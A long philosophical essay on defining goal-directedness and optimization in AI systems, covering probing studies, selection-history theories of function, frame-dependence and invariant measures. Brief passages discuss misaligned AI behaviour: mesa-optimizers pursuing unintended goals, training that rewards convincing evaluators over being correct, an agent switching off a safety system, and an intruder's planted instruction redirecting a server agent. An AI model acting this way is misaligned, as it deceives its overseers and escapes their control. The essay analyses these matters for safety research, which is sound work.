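Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid specifying an algorithm by training classifiers on examples. They compare choosing a policy at random with choosing a reward function at random and taking a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies. If the second method produces a certain policy once in 10,000 tries, that policy's goal-directedness is about 105.

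A stricter version rewards only a few states or moves, because a system has to look further ahead when rewards are sparse. Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier that predicts which method produced a policy. If it assigns the more goal-directed method a probability of 80%, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The most useful feature was whether a policy ever stays in the same state, followed by how many states it can reach. Both features describe what the policy does, so this part of the study is a behavioural test.

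Xu and Rivera also experimented with the internal activations of the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on maths problems using the prediction error on every token, and others using the error on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their activations. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of maths problems by how sparse or dense their training errors were. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary and admit that it is hard to establish which systems are truly goal-directed.

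This classifier probably doesn't detect goals and may only detect how much feedback a copy received. The error on a random token equals, on average, the error over the whole text, so all the copies learn to predict the same thing from different amounts of feedback. Training on one token doesn't give a model a distant outcome to plan for.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach because different systems, or even different parts of one system, can realize the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to identify the task from the raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but that seems too strong. Running a network on a few examples would usually reveal which task it had learned, so the weights do determine the task, even though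 they are hard to read. For instance, reordering ten inner neurons can give over three million different lists of weights for networks that behave identically.

Their other objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is aware only of looking for something yellow. Hubinger and colleagues would presumably say that the mouse's mesa-objective is finding yellow things, which coincides with finding cheese in the environment where it learned to search. Giving the mouse a piece of yellow rubber would test whether the difference affects its behavior, but wouldn't settle which of the two should be called its goal.

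### What probes found in a language-model agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for the agent's beliefs and plans rather than a general sign that it has goals. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, receives a text map of a grid with walls and must reach a goal square one move at a time. On grids 7 squares wide, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on grids 15 squares wide.

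The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from activations recorded just before the model started to reason. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On grids 11 squares wide, it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the agent may have been heading efficiently for a goal whose position it had misjudged. But for every grid size, the real grid fitted the agent's moves better overall.

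Another set of probes was trained to predict the agent's next moves. The best probe predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning and 41.5% from activations before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activations before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the maze themselves.

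But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the agent's choices only when they changed every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. They describe these experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the maps they decoded cause the agent's behaviour.

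Activations that encode the goal square's location don't show that reaching it is the agent's objective, since they also carry some information about the walls. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it associates keys with progress in games. Finding a mesa-objective would require showing that the agent scores its possible plans by how close they bring it to the goal or the key, which the probes didn't test.

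### Which choices remain

A claim to have found a search inside a network is much more credible if the researcher chose the kind of map in advance and the map still works on unfamiliar inputs. The researcher should also try the same method on an untrained copy of the network. If the method finds a search there too, the result is weak evidence of what the trained network learned. This comparison reintroduces a baseline, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't mention.

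These requirements exclude Putnam's rock and should expose most maps that perform the computation themselves instead of finding it in the network. They leave open whether the gate computes "and" or "or", and where to draw the system's boundary. Suppose the server agent writes down three ways to restore the backup, rates each one and chooses the best. The search is visible in the text, but each pass through the weights may only choose the next token. The weights and the sampling loop together then contain a search, though the weights alone may not.

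Whether a network counts as an optimizer under a mechanistic definition therefore depends on the boundary, the level of detail and the permitted maps, but not on how well anyone can already predict the network. Filan can still call UCB an optimizer after he has understood its code. But if one laboratory finds a search only with a flexible map and another finds none with a linear map, the theorem doesn't determine which result is correct. They would have to test whether the flexible map also predicts what the network does when someone adds a wall.

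## Definitions based on history: what a thing was selected to do

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Anyone who understands hearts can predict both effects from their structure, yet only pumping seems to be what a heart is for. One explanation is that people have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the noise helped nobody to survive. Many philosophers of biology define functions in this way. If goals also come from history, then a system's goals are a fact about its past and don't depend on who is looking at the system or how well they understand its code.

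### Why there are still hearts

Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of this idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his formula says that the function of X is Z if

- Z is a result of X being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

This definition includes too much. In a counterexample by Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Later versions, such as Ruth Millikan's (1984) and Karen Neander's (1991), require a history of selection. For Neander, an organ's function is its selected effect, which is whatever earlier organs of the same type did that helped an animal's ancestors pass on their genes and led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. García-Valdecasas and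 Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticise this theory but call it the most widely accepted historical account of function in biology.

On this account, a part can have a function it can't perform. A damaged pineal gland that produces no melatonin still has the function of producing it, because earlier pineal glands produced it. People may also not know what a part's function is. William Harvey described the heart's pumping in 1616 without knowing about natural selection, and some critics conclude that selection can't be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that she is explaining a theoretical term of modern biology, not analysing the everyday concept.

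In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed a very different account, in which a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole that we have chosen to analyse. The heart's function is to pump if we are analysing how the body delivers oxygen, but to thump if we are analysing how the chest makes sounds that a doctor can hear. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) points out that the same method can give a part a function in causing disease or death. Cummins accepts that a heart that can't pump lacks the function of pumping. Functions in his sense are frame-dependent because they vary with the capacity we choose, but people who analyse the same capacity can agree on what each part contributes to it.

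### The liver, the cap and whatever made them

Cummins's account gives Filan's liver a function in earning money once someone analyses his capacity to earn. The selected-effects account gives it no such function, because livers evolved long before money existed. That account can count removing toxins as a function, because doing so helped our ancestors survive.

Filan explained the link between his liver and his income by evolution, which he regards as roughly an optimization process for agents that reproduce a lot. The suggestion that such things are "downstream from an optimizer" develops the same idea. In the discussion, Filan's objection about the Earth's crust and Holiday Inns led to the added condition that the optimizer must be among the thing's causes. This excludes the crust, which formed long before anyone built hotels. It may not exclude the liver, because a man who spends his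 salary on good medical care is among the causes of his liver's present condition. The selected-effects account is stricter, because it requires the effect to explain why the thing is there.

Even so, Wright's and Neander's versions can disagree. Suppose a man pays for a liver transplant only so that he can go back to work. The new liver is in his body because it will raise his income, and Wright meant his formula to include things that are there because of what they will do. The liver has therefore acquired the function of raising income on Wright's version, while on Neander's it has the same function as any other liver.

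The bottle cap is there because a manufacturer wanted something to keep water in, so keeping water in is its function. But the manufacturer's wanting also needs an explanation, and explaining it in terms of functions would be circular if those functions depended on what somebody wanted.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an exact replica of himself that forms when particles happen to collide. The replica, known as Swampman, would talk and act so much like Davidson that his friends wouldn't notice the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the selected-effects account, the thing pumping in his chest has no function. If beliefs and desires also depend on selection, he has none.

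*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this "an arguably bad result", and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents the case as a challenge to evolutionary theories of representation. Fred Dretske defended the result with another imagined accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car. The replica's fuel gauge doesn't move, but it isn't broken, even if we want to say it is, because nobody designed it to measure anything. Millikan and Neander argue that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid that looked and tasted like water wouldn't be water unless it was H₂O, even if people called it "water". Similarly, beliefs and desires may consist in a history of selection, even if Swampman seems to have them.

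These replies may work for a theory of belief, but they don't help someone who wants to know what a machine will do. If a random number generator happened to produce the server agent's exact weights, the resulting network would restart the backup every night, just as the trained one does. Under a definition based on history, only the trained network would have a goal, even though a developer has every reason to treat the two alike. The chance of this happening is negligible, so a network's history can still be excellent evidence of what it will do.

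### Flies, food, or small dark moving things

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural habitat are usually flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether the function of the frog's visual system is to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. If the two always occur together, selection seems unable to favour detecting one over the other. Snapping at a thrown lead pellet is a mistake under the first description and a success under the second.

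The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for those effects that caused it to spread. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, even though the two always occurred together. But this doesn't settle whether the frog's visual system was selected for getting food or for detecting small, dark, moving things, because both caused it to spread. Frogs with this system did better because they got food, and they got it by detecting such things.

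Neander takes the content of the frog's signal to be the small, dark, moving thing, because the frog's eyes and brain can't respond to how nutritious something is, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. Millikan considers what the systems that use the signal need to do their job, so on her theory the content is something like food. Dennett doesn't think the question of what the signal represents needs a definite answer.

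The same problem affects organs that represent nothing. Neander gives the example of a gene that changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope took up more oxygen, so it could move to higher ground, where it found richer pasture, became healthier and was more likely to survive and reproduce. Each of these effects helped the gene spread. By the same reasoning, the liver was selected for removing toxins, keeping its owner healthy and helping its owner have children. Selection history rules out the owner's bank balance as something the liver was selected to affect, but it doesn't single out one of these three effects as the liver's function.

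### Which past, and whose

We also have to choose which period of selection counts. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors because they were useful for flight, but an emu's wings no longer have that function. Feathers may have spread first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection counts, but critics doubt that anyone can say exactly when one function ends and another begins.

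The choice of population also matters. Justin Garson's version of the theory includes selection within a single lifetime, such as competition between connections in a brain, where parts are retained instead of reproducing. If retention alone were enough, stones on a beach would have functions, because hard stones outlast soft ones. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson counts an effect as a function only if it made a difference within a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing. Stones mostly don't affect each other's chances in this way. He also argues, against several critics, that this choice of population isn't arbitrary.

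Christie, Brusse and colleagues object that the theory oversimplifies selection. For example, a colour may help a predator while it is rare but harm it once it is common, because prey learn to avoid the common colour. Okasha replies that this may matter less if populations with such traits usually settle into a stable balance.

These choices make functions frame-dependent but not observer-relative, because two biologists who agree on the period, the population and the level of description are asking about the same past events. Evidence of those events is usually gone for extinct animals, whereas a developer may have a complete record of how her network was trained.

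The organizational account is a rival that does not rely on past selection. It says that a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organized system that in turn maintains the part. The heart circulates blood that keeps the rest of the body and the heart itself alive, so Swampman's heart would have a function almost as soon as it started beating. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that the account becomes historical once it has to explain what parents pass on to their offspring. The account also seems to imply that most neural networks have no functions, because a network's weights don't depend on its outputs to keep existing. The server agent might be an exception if it maintained the machine it ran on.

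### Having a function without pursuing it

Even when everyone agrees on a thing's function, the historical account doesn't show that the thing pursues it. A heart has the function of pumping, but few people would say that it tries to pump. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that goals require a particular kind of history. His example of a network with a function but no goal is AlexNet, which labels images. In training, it received the correct label after each guess, and its guesses had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, actions affect what the system faces later, and training can reinforce an action because of what it makes possible later.

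One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a simulated mouse in a hallway can eat a crumb worth 5 or go into the kitchen, where there is cheese worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program applies each correction in full. The first time the mouse eats the cheese, the estimate for eating it rises to 10, but the estimate for entering the kitchen is still zero. The next time it enters the kitchen, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The mouse now prefers the kitchen to the crumb, although entering the kitchen has never earned it anything directly.

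According to Butlin, this sensitivity to the consequences of its actions makes the system an agent with a goal, even if its developers later freeze its weights. Programs for choosing between slot machines usually don't qualify, because their choices don't change the options they face next. UCB is one that doesn't qualify, so Butlin's agents are a narrower class than Filan's optimizers.

On Butlin's account, two systems can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Someone could record every move of a trained agent and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin says the second network isn't an agent, because its training took no account of where the moves lead. But if those moves switch off a safety system, they do so regardless of how the network learned them. Butlin says he isn't trying to describe what it is to have a goal in mind, or how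 goal-directed behaviour differs from habit in animals. A developer may care more about those questions than about the one he answers.

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word aren't agents, because their outputs during that training don't affect their inputs. Developers now add more training. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a stage in which a model earns rewards for answers that a computer can check, and learns to reason in steps, abandon dead ends and try other approaches. This seems to meet Butlin's condition, because each step becomes part of the input for the next.

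### Does training count as selection?

Natural selection needs many organisms that vary, while training usually changes one network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the variation is in the network's random starting weights, from which training selects a configuration that works, and adds that this selection is strongly directed. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight should reduce the error, then makes that change. A weight therefore first gets a new value because the value is predicted to reduce the error, not because it has already done so. The value survives later steps only if it keeps working.

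Butlin thinks the analogy is good enough, because training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can produce functions, as natural selection does, so no population is needed. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also bases the standards for a language model's success or failure on its training, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the function of a set of weights as its role in reducing training error.

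But there is less agreement about what that function is. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to answer two castaways using only the statistics of their signals. It may never have seen a coconut, so its messages don't seem to be about coconuts. They argue that language models can nevertheless have internal states that are about the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to accept that predicting text is not enough to give a model a function that involves the world, and look for one in other parts of the model's history.

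*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the first stage of training makes a model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also thinks that the human raters are the ones connected with the world, and that the model is connected only through them. A model loses reward for a mistake only if a rater notices it, unlike a frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at the wrong things.

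The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. If training preserved the new weights because their answers convinced people, then convincing people is their selected effect. The answers may also be true, but their truth would be a by-product, like the heart's thumping, because it doesn't explain why training kept the weights.

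The period and the population matter here too. Suppose a model learned to complete sonnets in its first stage of training, and no later stage depended on sonnets. If only recent selection counts, this ability has lost its function, like the emu's wings. Or suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model to give correct answers and releases the one that keeps users talking longest. Selection within each training run favoured correct answers, but selection among the 20 versions favoured long conversations.

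### A network that goes where the coin used to be

*International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it had been. This example raises the same problem as the frog, because training rewarded the agent for getting the coin, and the agent got it by going to that place.

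If the function is whatever earned the reward, then the agent's function is to collect the coin, and it fails when the coin moves. But if the network never responded to the coin itself, Neander's reasoning suggests that training can't have selected it for responding to the coin. On that reading, the agent still performs its function when the coin moves. Only the second reading predicts where the agent will go, but to apply it we must first test the network's behaviour or internal workings to learn what it responds to.

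A more varied training history would help show which rule was selected. If the coin is in the same place in all 1,000 training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to that place" both earn 1,000 rewards. If it is somewhere else in ten levels, the second rule earns only 990, so there is some selection pressure towards the first. A training history therefore contains its own perturbation class, which nobody can change afterwards to get a different verdict, though it may still be too narrow to distinguish the rules.

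*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many examples of this kind involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why an agent shouldn't collect keys and ignore the chests they open. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. Hubinger and colleagues feared that a trained network might optimize for something other than what training selected it to do. If we define a network's goal as whatever it was selected to do, we can only describe such a network as malfunctioning, and we have no name for what it is pursuing instead. The definition has the same problem with people who use contraception, since evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants.

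### Copied, merged and edited weights

Every copy of a trained network should have the functions of the original. A copy has its weights because training produced them in the original, whereas Swampman lacks functions because he resembles Davidson only by coincidence. Neander and Alex Rosenberg propose tracing a trait back through whatever mechanism passed it on, and dividing its lineage where selection for an effect starts or stops. Copying a file seems to be such a mechanism.

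History-based definitions are harder to apply to merged networks, which developers sometimes make by averaging the weights of two networks. If a weight is 0.8 in one network and −0.4 in the other, it is 0.2 in the merged one, a value that training may never have selected in either. A child also has two parents, but it inherits mostly intact copies of their genes. The merged network may have abilities from both originals, yet no process has selected its particular combination of weights for anything. If the developers make 50 merged networks and keep the one that writes the best code, they begin a new selection history. If an engineer edits a few weights by hand, their function comes from her intention, so it is more like the bottle cap's. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes explaining what a model's internal states represent without appealing to selection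 histories.

A goal can also come from a prompt or a file, as with the server agent's note to keep the backup running, which probably never appeared in training. Millikan calls the function in such cases a derived proper function, which a new thing gets from the older mechanism that produces or uses it. An antibody against a new disease has the function of fighting that disease, although no ancestor encountered it, because the immune system evolved to make antibodies against whatever diseases appear. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected-effects theory needs this category. If training selected the model for following instructions, the note gives the agent a derived function of keeping the backup running. An intruder's line telling the agent to leave the backup off would also give it a derived function, the opposite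 one, unless training also selected the model for checking who wrote the instructions.

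## Requiring the verdict to hold across descriptions

Criteria based on prediction, internal mechanism or selection history each narrow down the verdict on a system, but someone still has to choose a boundary, a level of detail or a period. We could instead accept that a system has many descriptions and look for a verdict that holds across them. A system might count as an optimizer if it passes the test under at least one description, under every description, or under every description that meets certain conditions.

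### Some frame, every frame, every admissible frame

If a system only has to qualify as an optimizer in some frame, nearly everything qualifies. The capped bottle passes Flint's test if the description records ripples, and the billiard table passes if the description records only which balls are moving. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable can count as an agent if the utility function can be chosen freely. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule of behaviour differs between at least two situations, which excludes a rock that always lies still. But a coarse enough frame can make a fixed rule seem to change, as with the barrier that opens only for red tickets.

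Requiring the verdict to hold in every frame excludes nearly everything, because some frames have a single state or a time horizon of a nanosecond, and in those nothing moves from a larger set of states to a smaller one. In *Invariance Symmetry and Meaning*, Suppes describes a more general result that goes back to Adolf Lindenbaum and Alfred Tarski: only logical relations are preserved under every one-to-one mapping of the world onto itself. "Is the same thing as" is preserved, but "is heavier than" isn't, because a mapping can swap a feather and a brick. A mapping can also swap a chess program and a pebble, so no property that the program has and the pebble lacks is preserved under every mapping.

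The remaining option is to require the verdict to hold in every admissible frame. A redescription is admissible if it is a change of frame under which a genuine property has to stay the same. It is hard to say which redescriptions are admissible without picking the ones that give the answer we wanted.

### Four properties, four choices

Abel and colleagues think that every verdict on agency depends on a frame. They start from a definition, due largely to Xabier Barandiaran and others in 2009, on which an agent has four properties: it is an individual separate from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adapts its actions to them.

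They argue that applying each of these four properties requires a choice. An individual needs a boundary, and nearly every agent has several plausible ones. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall, but the formal method they cite for deciding such cases, from Kenton and colleagues, gives answers that depend on the variables in the model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Only some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, separates meaningful goals from these. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count. Since an agent needs all four properties, they conclude that agency itself is frame-dependent, and they expect the same of other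 definitions.

They say that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. A proof would also have to close a gap in their argument. The separate claims concern "nearly all" agents or the existence of certain cases, but the conclusion is about any measurement of agency. Also, even if each of the four properties varies with the frame, their combination does not have to. Suppose a system is an individual only with a wide boundary and the source of its actions only with a narrow one. Both properties depend on the frame, but the system never has both in the same frame, so it is not an agent in any frame.

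A measurement can require a frame and still give the same result in every frame. For example, to calculate the length of a stick from the coordinates of its ends, we have to choose axes. If the ends are at (0, 0) and (3, 4), the length is √(9 + 16) = 5. If we turn the axes so that the stick lies along one of them, the far end is at (5, 0) and the length is still 5. Abel and colleagues show that people need to choose a frame. They also give good examples in which the result changes with the frame, but they don't give a general reason why it must.

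They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for some of them. A principle about which goals are meaningful is part of the definition of an agent, not a way of describing the thermostat, and two people who disagree about it are asking different questions.

### An alternative without frames?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object in a footnote that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not an objective feature. But the passenger's speed relative to the track also depends on a frame without depending on anyone's perspective, so the objection works only against the view that agency is observer-relative.

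Their own proposal is a necessary condition for agency, based on how a system processes information. They sort systems into three classes:

- A Class I system has no memory. It scales its input by a factor that the input can't affect, as a resistor does.
- A Class II system can have memory, but it transforms its input by a fixed rule. Their example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received.
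- A Class III system has a rule that changes with its own activity, and only systems in this class could be agents.

If Tₜ is the rule at time t, a Class III system follows

outputₜ = Tₜ(inputₜ), Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, outputₜ).

This also depends on whether we count T as part of the system's state. If we do, the system follows one fixed rule, G, and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues treat the ordinary memristor this way, counting its changing resistance as a change of state under a fixed law. Their Class III example is a memristor with two more quantities, a gain and an offset. These also change by fixed equations, but Kagan and colleagues count this as the rule changing. The added quantities change more slowly than the rest, so the real distinction may be timescale.

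Thermostats raise a similar problem. On/off thermostats are in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats are in Class II, even though "bang-bang" means switching fully on or off. The simulated Class I thermostat switches on a fixed timetable, whatever its input. The classes may still be useful, but two laboratories would have to agree on what counts as state and what counts as rule before using them.

### Objectivity as invariance

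Physicists routinely rely on choices of this kind. Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, invariance, and convention*, note that many people think a representation based on conventional choices can't be objective, and they argue against treating convention and objectivity as opposites. The usual way to reconcile the two is to look for what stays the same when the convention changes. Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl: "Objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms." An automorphism is a rearrangement that preserves a thing's structure, such as a quarter turn of a square.

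The philosopher Robert Nozick made this a general theory in 2001. *Objectivity as Independence* (Reutlinger, 2021) quotes him as saying that an objective fact is "invariant under all admissible transformations". A bottle's shape is objective because it stays the same when someone moves or turns the bottle. A review of Nozick's book in The New York Review of Books uses temperature scales as an example. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees centigrade is half as big as a rise from 20 to 40, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But 20 degrees centigrade isn't "twice as hot" as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

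Turning a bottle changes the world, as a disturbance does, while a new temperature scale changes only the description. The difference matters for optimizers because a ball that recovers from every push may still stop counting as an optimizer when someone relabels its positions.

Reutlinger objects that Nozick's account makes objectivity too easy to attain. Reutlinger's own political convictions would count as objective, because they would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars. He therefore proposes always stating what a fact is independent of, and relative to which alternatives. He also restricts the idea to scientific evidence, which is objective if other scientists or other methods would have produced the same result and no known fact undermines the agreement. This is a theory of evidence, not of what exists, but it suggests that a verdict on whether something is an optimizer should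 hold across descriptions that could have led to a different verdict.

### Carrying a verdict from one frame to another

Speed differs between frames, but a law converts it from one frame to another, which is better than agreement. Anyone who knows the passenger's speed in the train can add the train's own speed to get her speed relative to the track. (Near the speed of light, the conversion formula is more complicated.) A similar law for agency would derive the verdict in one frame from the verdict in another and the relation between the two frames. A plain yes or no probably isn't enough for this, just as knowing that the passenger is moving relative to the train doesn't settle whether she is moving relative to the track.

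Parts of such a law exist. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines maps between frames, which are ways of dividing the world into agent and environment. In its example, a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, or a highway that is always worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. A map from the old frame to the new one matches each old option with a new one, and each new state of the environment with an old one, so that the outcomes agree. So whatever she could ensure in the old frame, such as a value of 5, she can still ensure in the new one. The law covers only what she can ensure, and it doesn't hold in reverse, because she can ensure 6 in the new frame but not in the old one.

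Jørgensen and colleagues come closer to a law for agency itself. Under their theorem about parts that never change their rules, a verdict of "not an agent" in the detailed model also holds in the coarse one. They describe this as a first example and want a fuller theory. They also show that a group can count as a collective agent under one standard of rationality but not under another, so a complete law would have to specify the standard too.

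A numerical measure can be easier to convert between descriptions than a yes-or-no verdict. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), a system with agency has some choice, its actions make a difference, and uncertainty about the next state given the present one differs from uncertainty about the present state given the next. "Choice" means that the available state doesn't completely determine the action. Suppose a chess program uses a random-number generator to choose between two equally good first moves. If the state is the position on the board, the program has one bit of choice. If the state also includes the generator, it has zero bits. The second number is the first minus the information that the generator gives about the move, so the amount of choice can be converted between descriptions much as speed can be converted between frames of reference. But the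 condition requires only that choice be above zero, so the program meets it under the first description and fails it under the second.

### Description lengths that agree up to a constant

The invariance theorem is the best-known result of this kind for definitions based on short descriptions. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data x. For two general-purpose programming languages A and B,

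K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Anyone who has a program in B can put the interpreter in front of it and run it in A. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither constant depends on x.

This invariance is real but weak for short descriptions. The cleaning robot's goal took 12 bits and its wall-following rule took 20, so with a 1,000-bit interpreter, the theorem allows either one to be the shorter of the two in another language. More data helps if one of the descriptions keeps making mistakes, because the number of bits needed to list the mistakes eventually exceeds any constant.

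More data doesn't help in the same way with the choice between agent and device, because the evidence for an agent has a ceiling that depends on the language. Orseau and colleagues note that if the prior depends only on length, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter for agents. Suppose a program that works out the best moves for any goal takes 500 bits. Building in the 12-bit goal gives a device of about 512 bits that makes the same moves. However long anyone watches the robot, the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, or 32 to 1 in a language with a 5-bit word for the planning program.

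A prior that also penalises computing time greatly weakens the theorem, because the device has to spend time on planning. But the answer then depends on how long each calculation takes on the chosen machine.

### Six demands on a measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a different kind of invariance. Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, so it shouldn't change the measured amount of optimization either. One attempt first subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility. It then takes the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and converts that share to bits.

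Suppose three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 3, are equally likely under the baseline, and the system achieves the best. The share is 3/4, or 0.42 bits. Now add an outcome worth −1,000 that can't happen. The share becomes 1,003/3,004, or 1.58 bits. An impossible outcome has changed the score, much as dummy variables changed Flint's ratio. (The essay says that such an outcome can make the score as low as one likes. By this calculation it instead approaches Yudkowsky's number, here log₂ 3.)

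A more systematic search ended in a negative result. It compares the distribution of outcomes after an action with a baseline distribution, and makes six demands on the score:

1. It changes smoothly, without jumps.
2. It stays the same if we multiply utility by a positive number.
3. It stays the same if we add a constant to utility.
4. It is zero if expected utility is the same as in the baseline.
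5. It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
6. If a lottery decides between two actions, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities.

Together these leave only

(expected utility after the action − expected utility in the baseline) / scale,

where the scale is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utility function. By the sixth demand, each outcome has a score of its own and an action's score is the average of these. By the fifth, the outcome scores rank every lottery as utility does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two scales which rank all lotteries alike can differ only by a constant and a positive factor, as centigrade and Fahrenheit do. The fourth demand fixes the constant. So a measure that meets all six is expected utility in other units, and unlikely to reveal anything that expected utility doesn't.

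Garrabrant's measure gives up the sixth demand. It asks for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as well as the action did. If p is the baseline and q the changed distribution, one measure of disturbance is

D(p, q) = the sum over outcomes of p log₂(p/q).

If a player wins half her games in the baseline and 80% with some action, the score is 0.32 bits. If she flips a coin to decide whether to take the action, she wins 65% of her games and the score is 0.07 bits, less than 0.16, the average of the scores with and without the action. A second formula gives a negative score when an action makes things worse.

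The measure meets the other five demands, but it doesn't solve the bottle cap problem. A perfect cap makes every outcome with escaped water impossible, so its score by this formula is infinite. If we swap p and q in the formula for disturbance, the score is ten bits again, or zero if the baseline has another intact cap. The demands make the score independent of how we write down the utility function, but they don't narrow the choice of baseline.

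### Rules of admission

We could still try to state which frames are admissible, for example with a rule that excludes padding. A variable is padding if the claim being tested isn't about it and leaving it out makes no prediction about the other variables worse. Garrabrant and colleagues have an exact rule with a similar purpose. If two of an agent's options always lead to the same outcomes, they delete one, and they do the same with states of the environment. That is sensible for decisions but removes too much for optimization. Suppose the ball's starting positions are the environment's options and only its final position counts as the outcome. All the starting positions in the basin of attraction then lead to the same outcome, so the rule would reduce the whole basin to a single position.

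A second rule would admit only variables that help to predict what happens and that someone can change. This excludes the mapping by which Putnam's rock runs a program, because the mapping predicts nothing outside the minutes it was made for. It also excludes the coordinate y = ln x, in which the ball did not converge, because anyone can put the ball exactly in the middle, where y has no value. A description of every molecule in the oil is excluded too, because nobody can set the molecules one by one. But a being that could set them would have to admit that description, in which nothing converges either, so the rule makes the verdict relative to the observer unless the frame lists the available instruments.

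The third rule would require several independent descriptions to agree. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when they must. Suppose a sealed box contains one of two chess programs, one that tries to win and one that tries to lose, and the program plays two batches of 50 games. Either batch is enough to tell which program is inside. The theorem implies that anyone whose hidden variables fully explain what the batches have in common can also tell, even an engineer who thinks only in terms of code, because those variables must contain any information that appears in both batches.

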